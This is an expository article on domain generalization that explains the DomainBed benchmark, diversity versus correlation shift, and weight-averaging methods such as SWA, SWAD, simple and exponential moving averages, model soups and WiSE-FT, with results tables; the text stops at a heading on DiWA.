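# Weight averaging, ensembles and flat minima in domain generalization

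## Domain generalization and the few methods that beat plain training

Domain generalization is the machine-learning problem of training a model on data from several sources so that it performs well on a source that played no part in training. Each source is a domain: a body of data with its own distribution. The usual example is PACS, a set of 9,991 images in seven classes, such as dogs and horses, which come in four styles: art paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches. An experimenter trains a classifier on the art, cartoons and photographs, then tests it on the sketches. The classes stay the same, but the sketches lack the color and most of the texture that help a classifier in the other three domains. The rules allow no sketches at all before the test, not even unlabeled ones. (A setting that permits unlabeled test images goes by another name, domain adaptation.)

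The plainest approach is to pool the images from all the training domains and adjust the network's weights until the average loss is as small as possible. This is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. For $n$ pooled examples $(x_i, y_i)$, a network $f$ with weights $\theta$, and a loss $\ell$ that measures the error on one example, ERM looks for the $\theta$ that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i;\theta),\, y_i).$$

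The ERM formula does not include domains. ERM assumes that test data resemble training data, and domain generalization deliberately violates that assumption. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) reports that ERM's accuracy on PACS was 96.6% on new images from the training domains (in-domain accuracy) and 85.3% on the held-out domain (out-of-domain accuracy), a drop of about eleven points.

Researchers spent a decade on training methods meant to close that gap. Many of these methods are designed to find something that stays constant across the training domains, since it may also hold in a new one. CORAL, for instance, matches the mean and covariance of the network's internal features across domains. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) tries to learn features for which the same linear classifier is optimal in every training domain. Many papers reported progress, but they used different datasets,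 networks and tuning rules, and some did not explain how they chose their settings.

### The DomainBed protocol

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms, including ERM, under identical conditions and released the test bed as DomainBed. DomainBed has seven image datasets. Two are synthetic variants of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the work on weight averaging mostly reports results on the other five. The last column of the table below gives ERM's average out-of-domain accuracy as Cha and colleagues list it.

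| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes | ERM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | art, cartoons, photos, sketches | 9,991 | 7 | 85.5 |
| VLCS | four photo collections | 10,729 | 5 | 77.5 |
| Office-Home | art, clip art, product shots, photos | 15,588 | 65 | 66.5 |
| Terra Incognita | wildlife cameras at four locations | 24,788 | 10 | 46.1 |
| DomainNet | clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photos, sketches | 586,575 | 345 | 40.9 |

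Accuracy varies widely around the averages, depending on which domain is held out. In the 2020 results, ERM reached 97.8% on PACS when photographs were held out and 77.9% when cartoons were. On DomainNet, it reached 60.6% on photographs and 12.8% on quick drawings.

The protocol holds out each domain in turn and trains on the rest. For these five datasets, training starts from a ResNet-50, a standard image network, pretrained on ImageNet's labeled photographs. For every algorithm and held-out domain, DomainBed trains 20 networks, each with a random setting of the hyperparameters (learning rate, batch size, weight decay, dropout and whatever the algorithm adds). It splits each domain 80/20, using the larger part for training or final testing and the smaller part to choose among the 20 networks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the study three times with fresh hyperparameters, starting weights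 and data splits, for a total of 45,900 networks.

Choosing among the 20 is harder here than in ordinary machine learning, because the experimenter has no validation data from the test domain. The usual DomainBed rule picks the network with the best accuracy on the pooled 20% splits of the training domains. A stricter-looking alternative holds out each training domain in turn and picks the settings with the best average accuracy on the held-out domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried an oracle rule that uses the test domain, though they don't consider it a valid way to benchmark. ERM's average over all seven datasets was 67.0% under the usual rule, 63.8% under the leave-one-out rule and 68.9% with the oracle. The selection rule therefore changed the score more than most algorithms did.

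Under the usual rule, the best of the eight specialized methods, CORAL, averaged 67.2% and the worst 65.5%. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules. ERM also beat the best previously published averages, for example 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, strong data augmentation (random crops, flips and color changes during training) and careful tuning, and they acknowledge that rival methods might also benefit from these changes. The study rules out the simple reading of the older papers, that each new algorithm had improved on plain training.

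A longer table in *SWAD* gives similar results on the five datasets above. ERM averages 63.3%, IRM 61.6% and CORAL 64.5%. Of the 14 specialized methods with a full set of scores, ten fall below ERM. Even CORAL's lead over ERM varies between the two sources. It is 1.2 points here but only 0.3 in the 2020 release, where ERM averages 63.8% and CORAL 64.1% on the same five datasets.

SWAD (stochastic weight averaging densely), which averages the weights from every step in a chosen stretch of a single ERM run, reached 66.9%. That is 3.6 points above ERM, or 2.7 above the 64.2% that Cha and colleagues got when they reran ERM with longer training on DomainNet. SWAD adds no term to the loss and makes almost no use of the domain labels. A year later, Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) improved on it with DiWA, which averages the weights of separately trained models, in *Diverse Weight Averaging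 for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), an optimizer that searches for flat minima directly, got 64.5% in the *SWAD* paper's comparison, level with CORAL.

### Two kinds of shift

A classifier can fail in a new domain because the inputs are unfamiliar, or because a familiar cue no longer predicts the label in the same way. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li et al., 2021) named these problems diversity shift and correlation shift and proposed a way to measure both.

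PACS is a case of diversity shift. Pencil strokes on white paper hardly occur in the training domains, but a sketch of a horse is still labeled as a horse. Colored MNIST, one of the two digit datasets in DomainBed, is a case of correlation shift. Its digits come in two colors, and in two of its three domains color predicts the label better than the digit's shape does. In the third domain, the link between color and label reverses. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out that domain and used the usual model selection rule, ERM scored 10.0% and IRM 10.1% on a two-class problem where chance is 50%. ERM scored so low because the network had learned to rely on color. With the oracle selection rule, IRM reached 65.2% and ERM 30.0%.

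The formal definitions concern features $z$ that do not determine the label, such as drawing style or color. Let $p$ and $q$ be the training and test distributions. Some of these features occur in only one of the two; call that set $S$. The rest occur in both; call that set $T$. Then

$$D_{\text{div}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_S |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz, \qquad D_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_T \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

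Diversity shift and correlation shift both lie between 0 and 1. Diversity shift is 1 if training and test images have no styles in common. For an example of correlation shift, suppose half the digits are red and half green in both domains. Red goes with the first label and green with the second nine times in ten in training, but only one time in ten at test. Each color then contributes 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.8), and half the total is 0.8. The square root reduces the weight of features that are rare in either domain. Ramé and colleagues use a simpler version, in which diversity shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, and correlation shift is a change in the distribution of labels given the input, $p(y\mid x)$.

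To estimate the two quantities on real data, Ye and colleagues trained a network to tell training examples from test examples, given both the image and its label. They then estimated each dataset's density over the features this network had learned and applied the formulas.

| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 | 0.08 |
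| Office-Home | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| CelebA (hair color, with gender as the false cue) | 0.02 | 0.29 |

The estimates are rough. The estimate for one medical dataset was 1.07, above the theoretical maximum, with an error bar of 0.80. Ye and colleagues also point out that the estimates don't measure difficulty. Office-Home, for example, has a fifth of PACS's diversity shift but much lower accuracy. Still, the DomainBed datasets in the table, except Colored MNIST, show diversity shift and almost no correlation shift, so a gain on them is weak evidence about how well a method handles spurious correlations.

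Ye and colleagues also compared 15 specialized algorithms with ERM on both groups of datasets, using a smaller network. None was consistently better than ERM on both. Three ranked above ERM under diversity shift and two others did under correlation shift, but all five ranked below it under the other type of shift. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a study of a more interpretable type of model, still divides distribution shifts into diversity and correlation shifts.

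### Averaging predictions and averaging weights

There are two simple ways to combine $M$ trained networks with weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$. An ensemble runs all of them on the input and averages their predictions:

$$f_{\text{ens}}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f(x;\theta_m).$$

If one network gives "horse" a probability of 0.7 and another gives it 0.4, the ensemble's answer is 0.55. Weight averaging takes the mean of the weights first and runs the single network that results:

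$$f_{\text{wa}}(x) = f\Big(x;\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\theta_m\Big).$$

An ensemble of ten costs ten times as much to run as one model. An average of ten costs the same as one.

For a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, the two formulas agree exactly. For a neural network, which is not linear, averaging the weights can produce a useless model even when every member is perfect. For example, a network with one input, $x$, can compute the absolute value of $x$ by adding the outputs of two hidden units with input weights 1 and −1, where each unit passes on its weighted input if positive and outputs zero otherwise. Swapping the two units changes the input weights to −1 and 1 but doesn't change the function. Averaging the two sets of weights makes both input weights 0, so the merged network always outputs 0, whereas an ensemble of the two networks still gets every answer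 right.

Larger networks have far more of this freedom, since the hidden units in any layer can be reordered without changing the function. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) reordered the units of one network to line up with those of another before averaging the two. This let them merge independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, with no loss barrier between them. For more than two networks, their procedure uses the mean of several unaligned models as its target, and *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this mean need not be a good model.

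The methods that do well on DomainBed skip the reordering and depend instead on linear connectivity, which means that loss stays low all along the straight line between two models' weights. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, test for it by evaluating the networks $\alpha\theta_1+(1-\alpha)\theta_2$ for values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The barrier is the highest error on the line minus the mean error of the two models, and they set the limit for connected models at two points. If the two models have 10% and 12% error and the worst point on the line has 12.5%, the barrier is 1.5 points and the models count as connected. If the worst point has 90% error, the barrier is 79 points, and a model halfway along the line is probably useless.

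Connectivity depends on how much training the two models share. Frankle and colleagues trained pairs of networks from the same random starting weights and varied only the order and augmentation of the data. For every network except a very small one for digits, error at points between the two trained networks rose to the level of random guessing. This rise disappeared when they first trained a single network and then trained two copies of it separately. The shared training needed was 3% of the total for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 and 20% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

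Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights share a long stretch of training. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, fine-tuned pairs of models from the same ImageNet weights and found no barrier between them, whether the new task was DomainNet photographs, DomainNet quick drawings or chest X-rays. Pairs trained from random weights had barriers, even when both models started from the same random weights. The fine-tuned pairs also ended up much closer together. On DomainNet photographs, the distance between their weights was 193, compared with 815 for the pairs trained from scratch.

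DomainBed models are good candidates for averaging because they start from the same pretrained network, but a shared start doesn't guarantee that averaging will work. Ramé and colleagues found that runs with extreme hyperparameters can drift too far apart to average well. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that text models fine-tuned from one pretrained model can end up in several separate low-loss regions, and that models in different regions generalize differently.

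### Flatness, bias and variance

Think of the loss as a landscape over all possible settings of the weights, with training as a descent into a valley. Flatness is how little the loss rises when the weights move slightly from where training left them, and sharpness is how much. With a single weight $w$, the curves $w^2$ and $100w^2$ both have their minimum at zero. Move $w$ by 0.1 and the loss rises by 0.01 on the flat curve and by 1 on the sharp one. For a real network Cha and colleagues define a robust loss, the worst training loss within a distance $\gamma$ of the current weights:

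$$\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\gamma}\ \hat{\mathcal{E}}(\theta+\Delta).$$

In a narrow valley, the robust loss is high even if the loss at the bottom is low. Weight averaging can help because ordinary training (ERM) tends to stop near the edge of a flat region. In the PACS loss surfaces plotted by Cha and colleagues, ERM solutions lie at the edge and their average lies near the middle.

When one trains the same model many times with different random choices, bias is the error of the average prediction, and variance is the spread of single runs around that average. Suppose five runs give a sketch of a horse probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 of being a horse, where the right answer is 1. The average prediction is 0.6, so the squared bias is 0.16. The variance is 0.04, and the two add up to 0.20, the average squared error of a single run. An ensemble that averages all five predictions has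 a squared error of 0.16, because averaging removes the variance but not the bias. Averaging would not have helped if all five networks had learned the same misleading cue.

Researchers have proposed four competing explanations for the gains on DomainBed. Cha and colleagues argue that averaging finds flatter minima, where a change of domain does less harm. Ramé and colleagues argue that a weight average behaves much like an ensemble and so reduces variance, which is large when test inputs look unlike the training inputs. A third explanation is that averaging makes checkpoint selection more reliable, because accuracy varies between checkpoints within a run and averaging reduces the risk of picking a bad one. The fourth is that different models learn to use different features, so combining them makes predictions less dependent on any one feature that might fail in a new domain.

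## Averaging the weights of a single training run

A training run produces thousands of sets of weights, and ordinary training (ERM) keeps one of them. Averaging several takes little extra computation because the run has already produced them, and weights from the same stretch of a run are usually close enough together that their average works as a model. The methods differ mainly in which training steps they include in the average.

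### Stochastic weight averaging

In 1988, David Ruppert proposed averaging the parameter values from an optimizer's successive steps, for problems much simpler than neural networks. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, adapted the idea to deep networks and called it stochastic weight averaging (SWA). SWA first trains a network in the usual way for about 75% of the planned epochs (passes over the training data). It then either holds the learning rate at a fairly high constant value and saves the weights once per epoch, or lowers and resets the rate in short cycles and saves the weights once per cycle. The final model uses the plain mean of the saved weights.

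Many image networks contain batch normalization, which rescales the activations inside the network using means and standard deviations collected during training. Those statistics don't fit the averaged weights, so SWA makes one more pass over the training data to collect new ones before the averaged network is used.

The high learning rate keeps the checkpoints different from one another. If it fell to nearly zero, as it does at the end of many training runs, the weights would stop moving, and averaging nearly identical checkpoints would change little. Izmailov and colleagues picture the run as circling a region of good weights without reaching its center. Under strong simplifying assumptions, training at a constant learning rate amounts to drawing weights from a Gaussian distribution centered on the minimum. With $d$ weights and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in each, nearly every draw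 lies about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from the center, while the mean of $k$ independent draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{d/k}$ from it. Averaging 25 draws would therefore cut the distance to a fifth. Checkpoints from one run are not fully independent, so the real reduction is smaller.

Averaging checkpoints can produce a model far more accurate than any of them. Izmailov and colleagues trained a wide ResNet at a fixed learning rate for 300 epochs on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. Individual checkpoints reached about 65% accuracy. The average of the checkpoints from epoch 140 onward reached 81.7%, compared with 80.8% for ordinary training with a decaying learning rate. Gains over a finished model are usually smaller. Ten extra epochs of SWA raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 76.2% to 77.0%.

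Training runs in domain generalization are short, which leaves SWA fewer sets of weights to average. Cha and colleagues fine-tune on DomainNet for 15,000 steps, or about six epochs, with 32 images from each training domain in every batch. Saving weights once per epoch in the last quarter of that run would yield only one or two sets. On PACS, a run of 5,000 steps covers the roughly 6,000 training images about 80 times. SWA can collect more sets of weights there, but it takes them all from the end of the run, and the network may start to overfit well before then.

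In their comparison, Cha and colleagues used SWA to average ten sets of weights from the last 20% of each run. With a constant learning rate, its mean accuracy over the five DomainBed datasets was 65.6%, well above the published 63.3% for ERM. On VLCS, however, it scored 76.6%, about a point below ERM. Late overfitting would explain this drop, which does not occur with SWAD, a method that stops averaging when validation loss rises.

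### How SWAD chooses the steps

SWAD changes SWA by collecting the weights at every step and using the validation loss on the training domains to decide where the average begins and ends. The learning rate stays constant. Let $L_1, L_2, \dots$ be the validation losses measured at regular intervals. The procedure's three settings are an optimum patience $N_s$, an overfit patience $N_e$ and a tolerance rate $r$.

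1. The start is the first measurement $s$ that none of the next $N_s-1$ measurements improves on.
2. SWAD then sets a loss threshold, $r$ times the mean of those $N_s$ losses:

$$\ell = \frac{r}{N_s}\sum_{j=0}^{N_s-1} L_{s+j}.$$

3. When $N_e$ measurements in a row exceed $\ell$, training stops. The end is the last measurement before that streak. If no such streak occurs, the average continues to the final step.
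4. The model is the mean of the weights at every training step from the start $t_s$ to the end $t_e$:

$$\theta_{\text{SWAD}} = \frac{1}{t_e-t_s+1}\sum_{t=t_s}^{t_e}\theta_t.$$

For a worked example, take $N_s=3$, $N_e=6$ and $r=1.3$, the values that Cha and colleagues use on most datasets. Suppose a run measures its validation loss every 100 steps and gets these values:

| Steps | Validation losses |
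|---|---|
| 100 to 400 | 0.90, 0.60, 0.45, 0.40 |
| 500 to 800 | 0.42, 0.44, 0.41, 0.48 |
| 900 to 1,200 | 0.56, 0.52, 0.57, 0.59 |
| 1,300 to 1,600 | 0.58, 0.61, 0.63, 0.66 |

The average starts at step 400 because the loss there, 0.40, is lower than the next two measurements. SWAD can identify this start only at step 600, once it has all three values. Their mean is 0.42, so the threshold is 1.3 × 0.42 = 0.546. The loss exceeds the threshold at step 900 but drops back to 0.52 at step 1,000, so the count of consecutive measurements above the threshold restarts. From step 1,100 to step 1,600, six measurements in a row exceed 0.546. Training stops at step 1,600, and the average ends at step 1,000.

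The resulting model is the mean of 601 sets of weights. Picking the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss would have kept only the weights from step 400. SWA would have sampled from the last 20% of these 1,600 steps, averaging only weights from the overfitted part of the run.

Cha and colleagues chose the two patience values on PACS and used them on every dataset. They set the tolerance to 1.2 on VLCS and 1.3 on the other datasets. They froze the batch normalization statistics at their pretrained values, so the statistics don't have to be recomputed for the averaged model. SWAD requires measuring validation loss two to six times as often as DomainBed normally does, which they estimate makes training 7% slower on PACS and 27% slower on DomainNet.

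### What SWAD gains

The table gives out-of-domain accuracy in percent. The ERM row comes from Cha and colleagues' rerun, whose longer training on DomainNet matches SWAD's.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, rerun | 84.2 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 47.8 | 44.0 | 64.2 |
| SWA, constant learning rate | 86.9 | 76.6 | 69.3 | 49.2 | 45.9 | 65.6 |
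| SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |

SWAD beats both ERM and SWA on every dataset. SWA averages only ten checkpoints, some of them probably overfitted, but still achieves about half of SWAD's 2.7-point gain over ERM.

The gains are uneven across domains. On PACS, SWAD adds 6.3 points when cartoons are the unseen domain and 5.9 when sketches are. It adds nothing on photographs, where ERM already scores 97.4%. On VLCS, accuracy on LabelMe, one of the four photo collections, falls from 64.7% to 63.3%. Accuracy improves in all six DomainNet domains, but it is still only 16.1% on quick drawings, up from 13.9%, so averaging evidently does not make up for features that the network never learned.

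SWAD doesn't change the training loss, so it can be combined with methods that do. Adding it to CORAL, which aligns the network's features across domains, raised average accuracy from 64.5% to 67.3%. This is only 0.4 points higher than SWAD with ERM, so most of the combined gain comes from averaging.

SWAD also works without domain labels, so Cha and colleagues could try it on ImageNet. They trained a ResNet-50 for 90 epochs and averaged the weights from every step in the last 20% of the run, without searching for an averaging window. SWA sampled weights once every three epochs over the same period. The tests covered images with added noise, blur or weather effects, images with swapped backgrounds, and ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes as paintings, origami, toys and other renditions. ImageNet-R is the closest of these to a DomainBed test, and SWAD's better accuracy on it is consistent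 with the DomainBed results.

Cha and colleagues support their flat-minima explanation with theorems and flatness plots. But the accuracy figures alone are not evidence for it over other explanations, and a simpler average performs nearly as well as theirs.

### The simple moving average

Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Ensemble of Averages*, drop the search for a start and an end. Their simple moving average (SMA) begins at step $t_0=100$ and takes in every later step:

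$$\hat\theta_t = \frac{t-t_0}{t-t_0+1}\,\hat\theta_{t-1} + \frac{1}{t-t_0+1}\,\theta_t \qquad (t>t_0).$$

Up to step $t_0$, $\hat\theta_t$ is the current weights. With $t_0 = 100$, the old average and the new weights count equally at step 101. At step 5,000, the new weights count for 1/4,901, the same as each earlier set since step 100. Training continues from the unaveraged weights, so the average does not affect the run. The method keeps only one extra copy of the weights in memory.

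The SMA averaged 66.5% on the five datasets, 0.4 points below SWAD. It scored 87.5% on PACS, 78.2% on VLCS, 70.6% on Office-Home, 50.3% on Terra Incognita and 46.0% on DomainNet. ERM averaged 64.0% in the same set of runs, so the SMA gained 2.5 points over its baseline. SWAD gained 2.7 points over its own baseline, only 0.2 more than the SMA.

The SMA involves no search for an interval, but validation data still determine where the average ends. Arpit and colleagues measure the validation accuracy of the averaged model, every 300 steps on most datasets, and keep the version that scores best. SWAD instead uses the validation loss of the unaveraged weights to choose which ones to average, which requires patience and tolerance settings. Testing the average directly removes the need for these settings, and the averaged model's accuracy also fluctuates less between checkpoints than the unaveraged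 model's.

The early start is more surprising, since weights from step 100 come from a barely trained classifier. Arpit and colleagues tried seven starting points between step 0 and step 8,000 in runs of 10,000 steps on PACS and Terra Incognita. Earlier starts generally gave better out-of-domain accuracy, except that starting at step 0 was slightly worse than starting at step 100. They suspect this is because the initial weights have high loss. These runs all began from a pretrained network. If training began from random weights, those from the first few hundred steps would be much less useful to average.

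They also varied how often the average takes in new weights. Sampling every 10 or 100 steps worked about as well as sampling every step, presumably because the weights barely change between neighboring steps. Sampling every 1,000 steps noticeably lowered accuracy on Terra Incognita. That interval gives about ten samples in a 10,000-step run, as many as SWA had in the comparison by Cha and colleagues. Dense sampling seems to be a safe default that takes little extra compute, though a hundred well-spaced samples may work as well as thousands.

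The step at which averaging starts is still a hyperparameter, although Arpit and colleagues call the method hyperparameter-free. The experiments that guided their choice used test accuracy on two of the benchmark's own datasets. They acknowledge that this risks leaking test information, and they respond by fixing the value at 100 for all datasets instead of tuning it. Any starting step early in training would have worked, so the leak probably explains little of the 2.5-point gain.

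The SMA also improved accuracy when the test images came from the same domains as the training images. Arpit and colleagues pooled all four domains of a dataset and split the images at random, so that training and test data came from the same mixture. The SMA raised accuracy from 94.4% to 96.8% on PACS and from 77.1% to 83.6% on Office-Home. The 6.5-point gain on Office-Home is larger than the SMA's 4.0-point gain on unseen domains in that dataset, which is hard to explain by domain shift alone.

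### Exponential moving averages

The most common running average in deep learning gives recent steps more weight than old ones. An exponential moving average (EMA) follows the rule

$$\theta^{\text{EMA}}_{t+1} = \alpha\,\theta^{\text{EMA}}_{t} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{t+1},$$

where the decay $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The weights from $j$ steps ago count in proportion to $\alpha^j$, so the average has an effective memory of about $1/(1-\alpha)$ steps.

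Cha and colleagues included an EMA with a decay of 0.99 in their comparison on PACS, and it did not significantly improve on ERM. The most likely reason is that this EMA depends almost entirely on recent steps. The latest 100 steps account for 63% of the average, and the latest 500 for more than 99%. In a run of 5,000 steps, the EMA therefore stays close to the current weights, and if the network drifts into a poor region over several hundred steps, the EMA drifts with it. The SMA would still include the thousands of steps before the drift.

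Izmailov and colleagues had also found that an EMA performs about as well as ordinary training, but they used a decaying learning rate, under which the weights hardly move by the end. Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, tested this more systematically on CIFAR and another set of small photographs. Their EMA performed best while the learning rate was still fairly high, and it beat ordinary training until the learning rate approached zero, when it matched the unaveraged network.

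Morales-Brotons and colleagues kept five EMAs with different decays during each run. On CIFAR-100, the EMA with the best peak performance had a decay of 0.998, a memory of about 500 steps. The EMAs with the longest memories failed because of their batch normalization statistics. Once these were recomputed from the training data, long averages worked well and often did better than short ones. A longer EMA might therefore have done well on PACS too, particularly with frozen statistics. The PACS comparison is evidence against a decay of 0.99, but it provides little evidence about exponential averaging in general.

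Research on EMA also suggests another explanation for the gains on DomainBed. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025), a study of averaging on an optimization benchmark, suggests that averaging reduces noise in the weights and may act as a substitute for lowering the learning rate. SWAD trains at a constant learning rate, so some of its lead over ERM might disappear if the ERM baseline used a good decay schedule. Morales-Brotons and colleagues used such a baseline, and EMA still generalized better. But their test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so the result doesn't show whether EMA would keep this advantage on unseen domains.

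### Newer tests under domain shift

SWAD remains a standard point of comparison. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists SWAD's original scores of 88.1% on PACS and 79.1% on VLCS. These scores are copied, so they add no new evidence, but two more recent studies ran single-run averaging again.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the larger test in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*. They trained 180 networks on Office-Home with five algorithms, including ERM, IRM and CORAL, and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. They then used SWAD's search to choose which saved checkpoints to average. This sparse version of SWAD reached 62.6% accuracy on the unseen domains, compared with 60.9% for the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. Its confidence also matched its accuracy more closely. The scores are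 lower than those of Cha and colleagues partly because Liu and colleagues report the mean score across all their runs, including those with poor hyperparameters.

Liu and colleagues updated the batch normalization statistics during training. When the averaged weights used the statistics of the first selected checkpoint, accuracy fell to 48.4%. The median loss stayed normal, but in 16 of the 180 runs the loss became enormous. Recomputing the statistics on 500 training batches fixed the problem. But it also makes the 1.8-point gain harder to interpret, because fresh statistics may help by themselves, and Liu and colleagues warn that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. Cha and colleagues and Arpit and colleagues froze the statistics, so fresh statistics cannot explain their gains.

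The other new test concerns domain adaptation, where training may use unlabeled images from the test domain. The thesis *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) applied SWAD to adversarial training, in which the network learns to classify images while making the two domains hard to tell apart. On four pairs of Office-Home domains, averaging raised accuracy from 59.2% to 60.4%, while a method that smooths only the classification loss reached 61.6%. The thesis attributes the difference to both objectives updating the same weights, which prevents averaging from smoothing only one of them. Sampling the weights only once every 400 steps may also have lowered SWAD's accuracy. SWAD added 2.8 points to CORAL, which also has a second objective, so the difficulty may be specific to adversarial training.

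## Averaging the weights of separately trained models

Models from separate training runs differ more than checkpoints from a single run, which share hyperparameters and data order and so tend to make the same mistakes. Averaging the weights of separately trained models can therefore cancel more errors. Starting every run from the same pretrained network usually keeps the weights close enough for averaging to work. The models are often already available from a hyperparameter search.

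### Model soups

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, proposed averaging the models from such a search. Their simplest recipe, the uniform soup, is the plain mean of all the weights. A few bad models can spoil it, so their main recipe, the greedy soup, checks each model on validation data:

1. Sort the models by validation accuracy and start with the best one.
2. Average the weights of the next model with those of all the models kept so far.
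3. Keep the new model if the average's validation accuracy does not fall. Otherwise drop it.
4. Continue to the end of the list.

Here is a greedy soup of four models, with invented accuracies:

| Model | Its own accuracy (%) | Accuracy of the soup with it (%) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0 | 80.0 | keep |
| B | 79.6 | 80.7 | keep |
| C | 79.1 | 80.4 | drop |
| D | 78.5 | 80.9 | keep |

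The final model is the mean of A, B and D. It includes D, the weakest of the four, because D improves the average. A greedy soup can't score below the best single model on the validation set, since it starts from that model.

The main experiment used CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions from the web. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a small version of it on ImageNet 72 times, each time choosing the learning rate, weight decay, training length, label smoothing and augmentation at random. They tested the models on ImageNet and on five shifted test sets: depictions such as paintings and toys (ImageNet-R); sketches; new ImageNet-style photographs; objects in varied scenes (ObjectNet); and photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassifies (ImageNet-A). Unlike DomainBed, this setup has only one training domain.

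| Method | ImageNet (%) | Mean of five shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 80.4 | 47.8 |
| Uniform soup | 80.0 | 51.5 |
| Greedy soup | 81.0 | 50.8 |
| Ensemble of all models | 81.2 | 50.8 |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.9 | 49.4 |

The greedy soup kept five of the 72 models and beat the best single model on both measures. The uniform soup scored slightly lower on ImageNet but did best under shift. ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. The second-best model scored 79.9% on ImageNet, half a point behind the best, but 43.9% on the shifted sets, four points behind. The greedy rule relies on ImageNet accuracy. When Wortsman and colleagues tried the models in random order instead of best first, the soup lost 0.2 points on ImageNet and gained about half a point under shift.

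With ViT-G, a much larger network, the greedy soup kept 14 of 58 models and reached 90.94% on ImageNet, a record at the time. The model with the best validation accuracy reached 90.72%. On the shifted sets, the soup scored 85.0% and the single model 84.4%. These gains are small, but they came on top of averaging within runs, since every model in the soup was already an exponential moving average of its own run. Soups gained less on ImageNet when the starting network was pretrained on a large set of labeled images instead of web-scale data. They may therefore also help less on DomainBed, where the starting network was pretrained on ImageNet's labels.

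### Averaging with the pretrained model

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, had earlier averaged a single fine-tuned model with the pretrained model it came from. Their method, WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning), uses the weights

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the pretrained model and $\theta_1$ the fine-tuned one. The pretrained model must already be able to do the task. CLIP can classify an image without fine-tuning by comparing it with a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and picking the closest match. The ResNet-50 in DomainBed has no classifier for the new classes until fine-tuning starts.

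The table gives results for a larger CLIP model than the one in the soups experiment.

| Model | ImageNet (%) | Mean of five shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Fine-tuned, all layers | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| WiSE-FT, all layers, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| Fine-tuned, final layer only | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| WiSE-FT, final layer only, α = 0.5 | 83.7 | 75.9 |

Fine-tuning all layers raised accuracy by almost ten points on ImageNet but lowered it by nearly five on the shifted test sets. The halfway average kept the whole gain on ImageNet and was more robust than either model. On ImageNet-A, fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 77.7% to 65.4%, while WiSE-FT raised it to 79.9%. α hardly needs tuning, since the best single value for the shifted sets would have reached 77.4%, only half a point more than the halfway average.

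The method also helped on six other shifts, including satellite images and wildlife photographs from new places. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it gained between 1.7 and 23.2 points on these shifts and lost at most 0.3 on the original distribution. CLIP without fine-tuning scored below 30% on the satellite and wildlife images, yet averaging its weights with the fine-tuned model's added 3.5 and 6.2 points, respectively.

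The final-layer results help explain why. The two models there differ only in a linear layer, so averaging their weights is the same as averaging their class scores. Wortsman and colleagues found that the models made different errors, and that the fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet while the pretrained model was more confident on most of the shifted sets. When the two disagree, the average usually follows the more confident model, which tends to be the better one for that kind of data.

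When WiSE-FT interpolates all layers, it also depends on a low-loss path between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights, and some kinds of fine-tuning may break this path. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) reports that medium values of α were no longer near-optimal after fine-tuning with masked images, and suggests that the fine-tuned weights had left the region they normally share with the pretrained model.

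### DiWA on DomainBed

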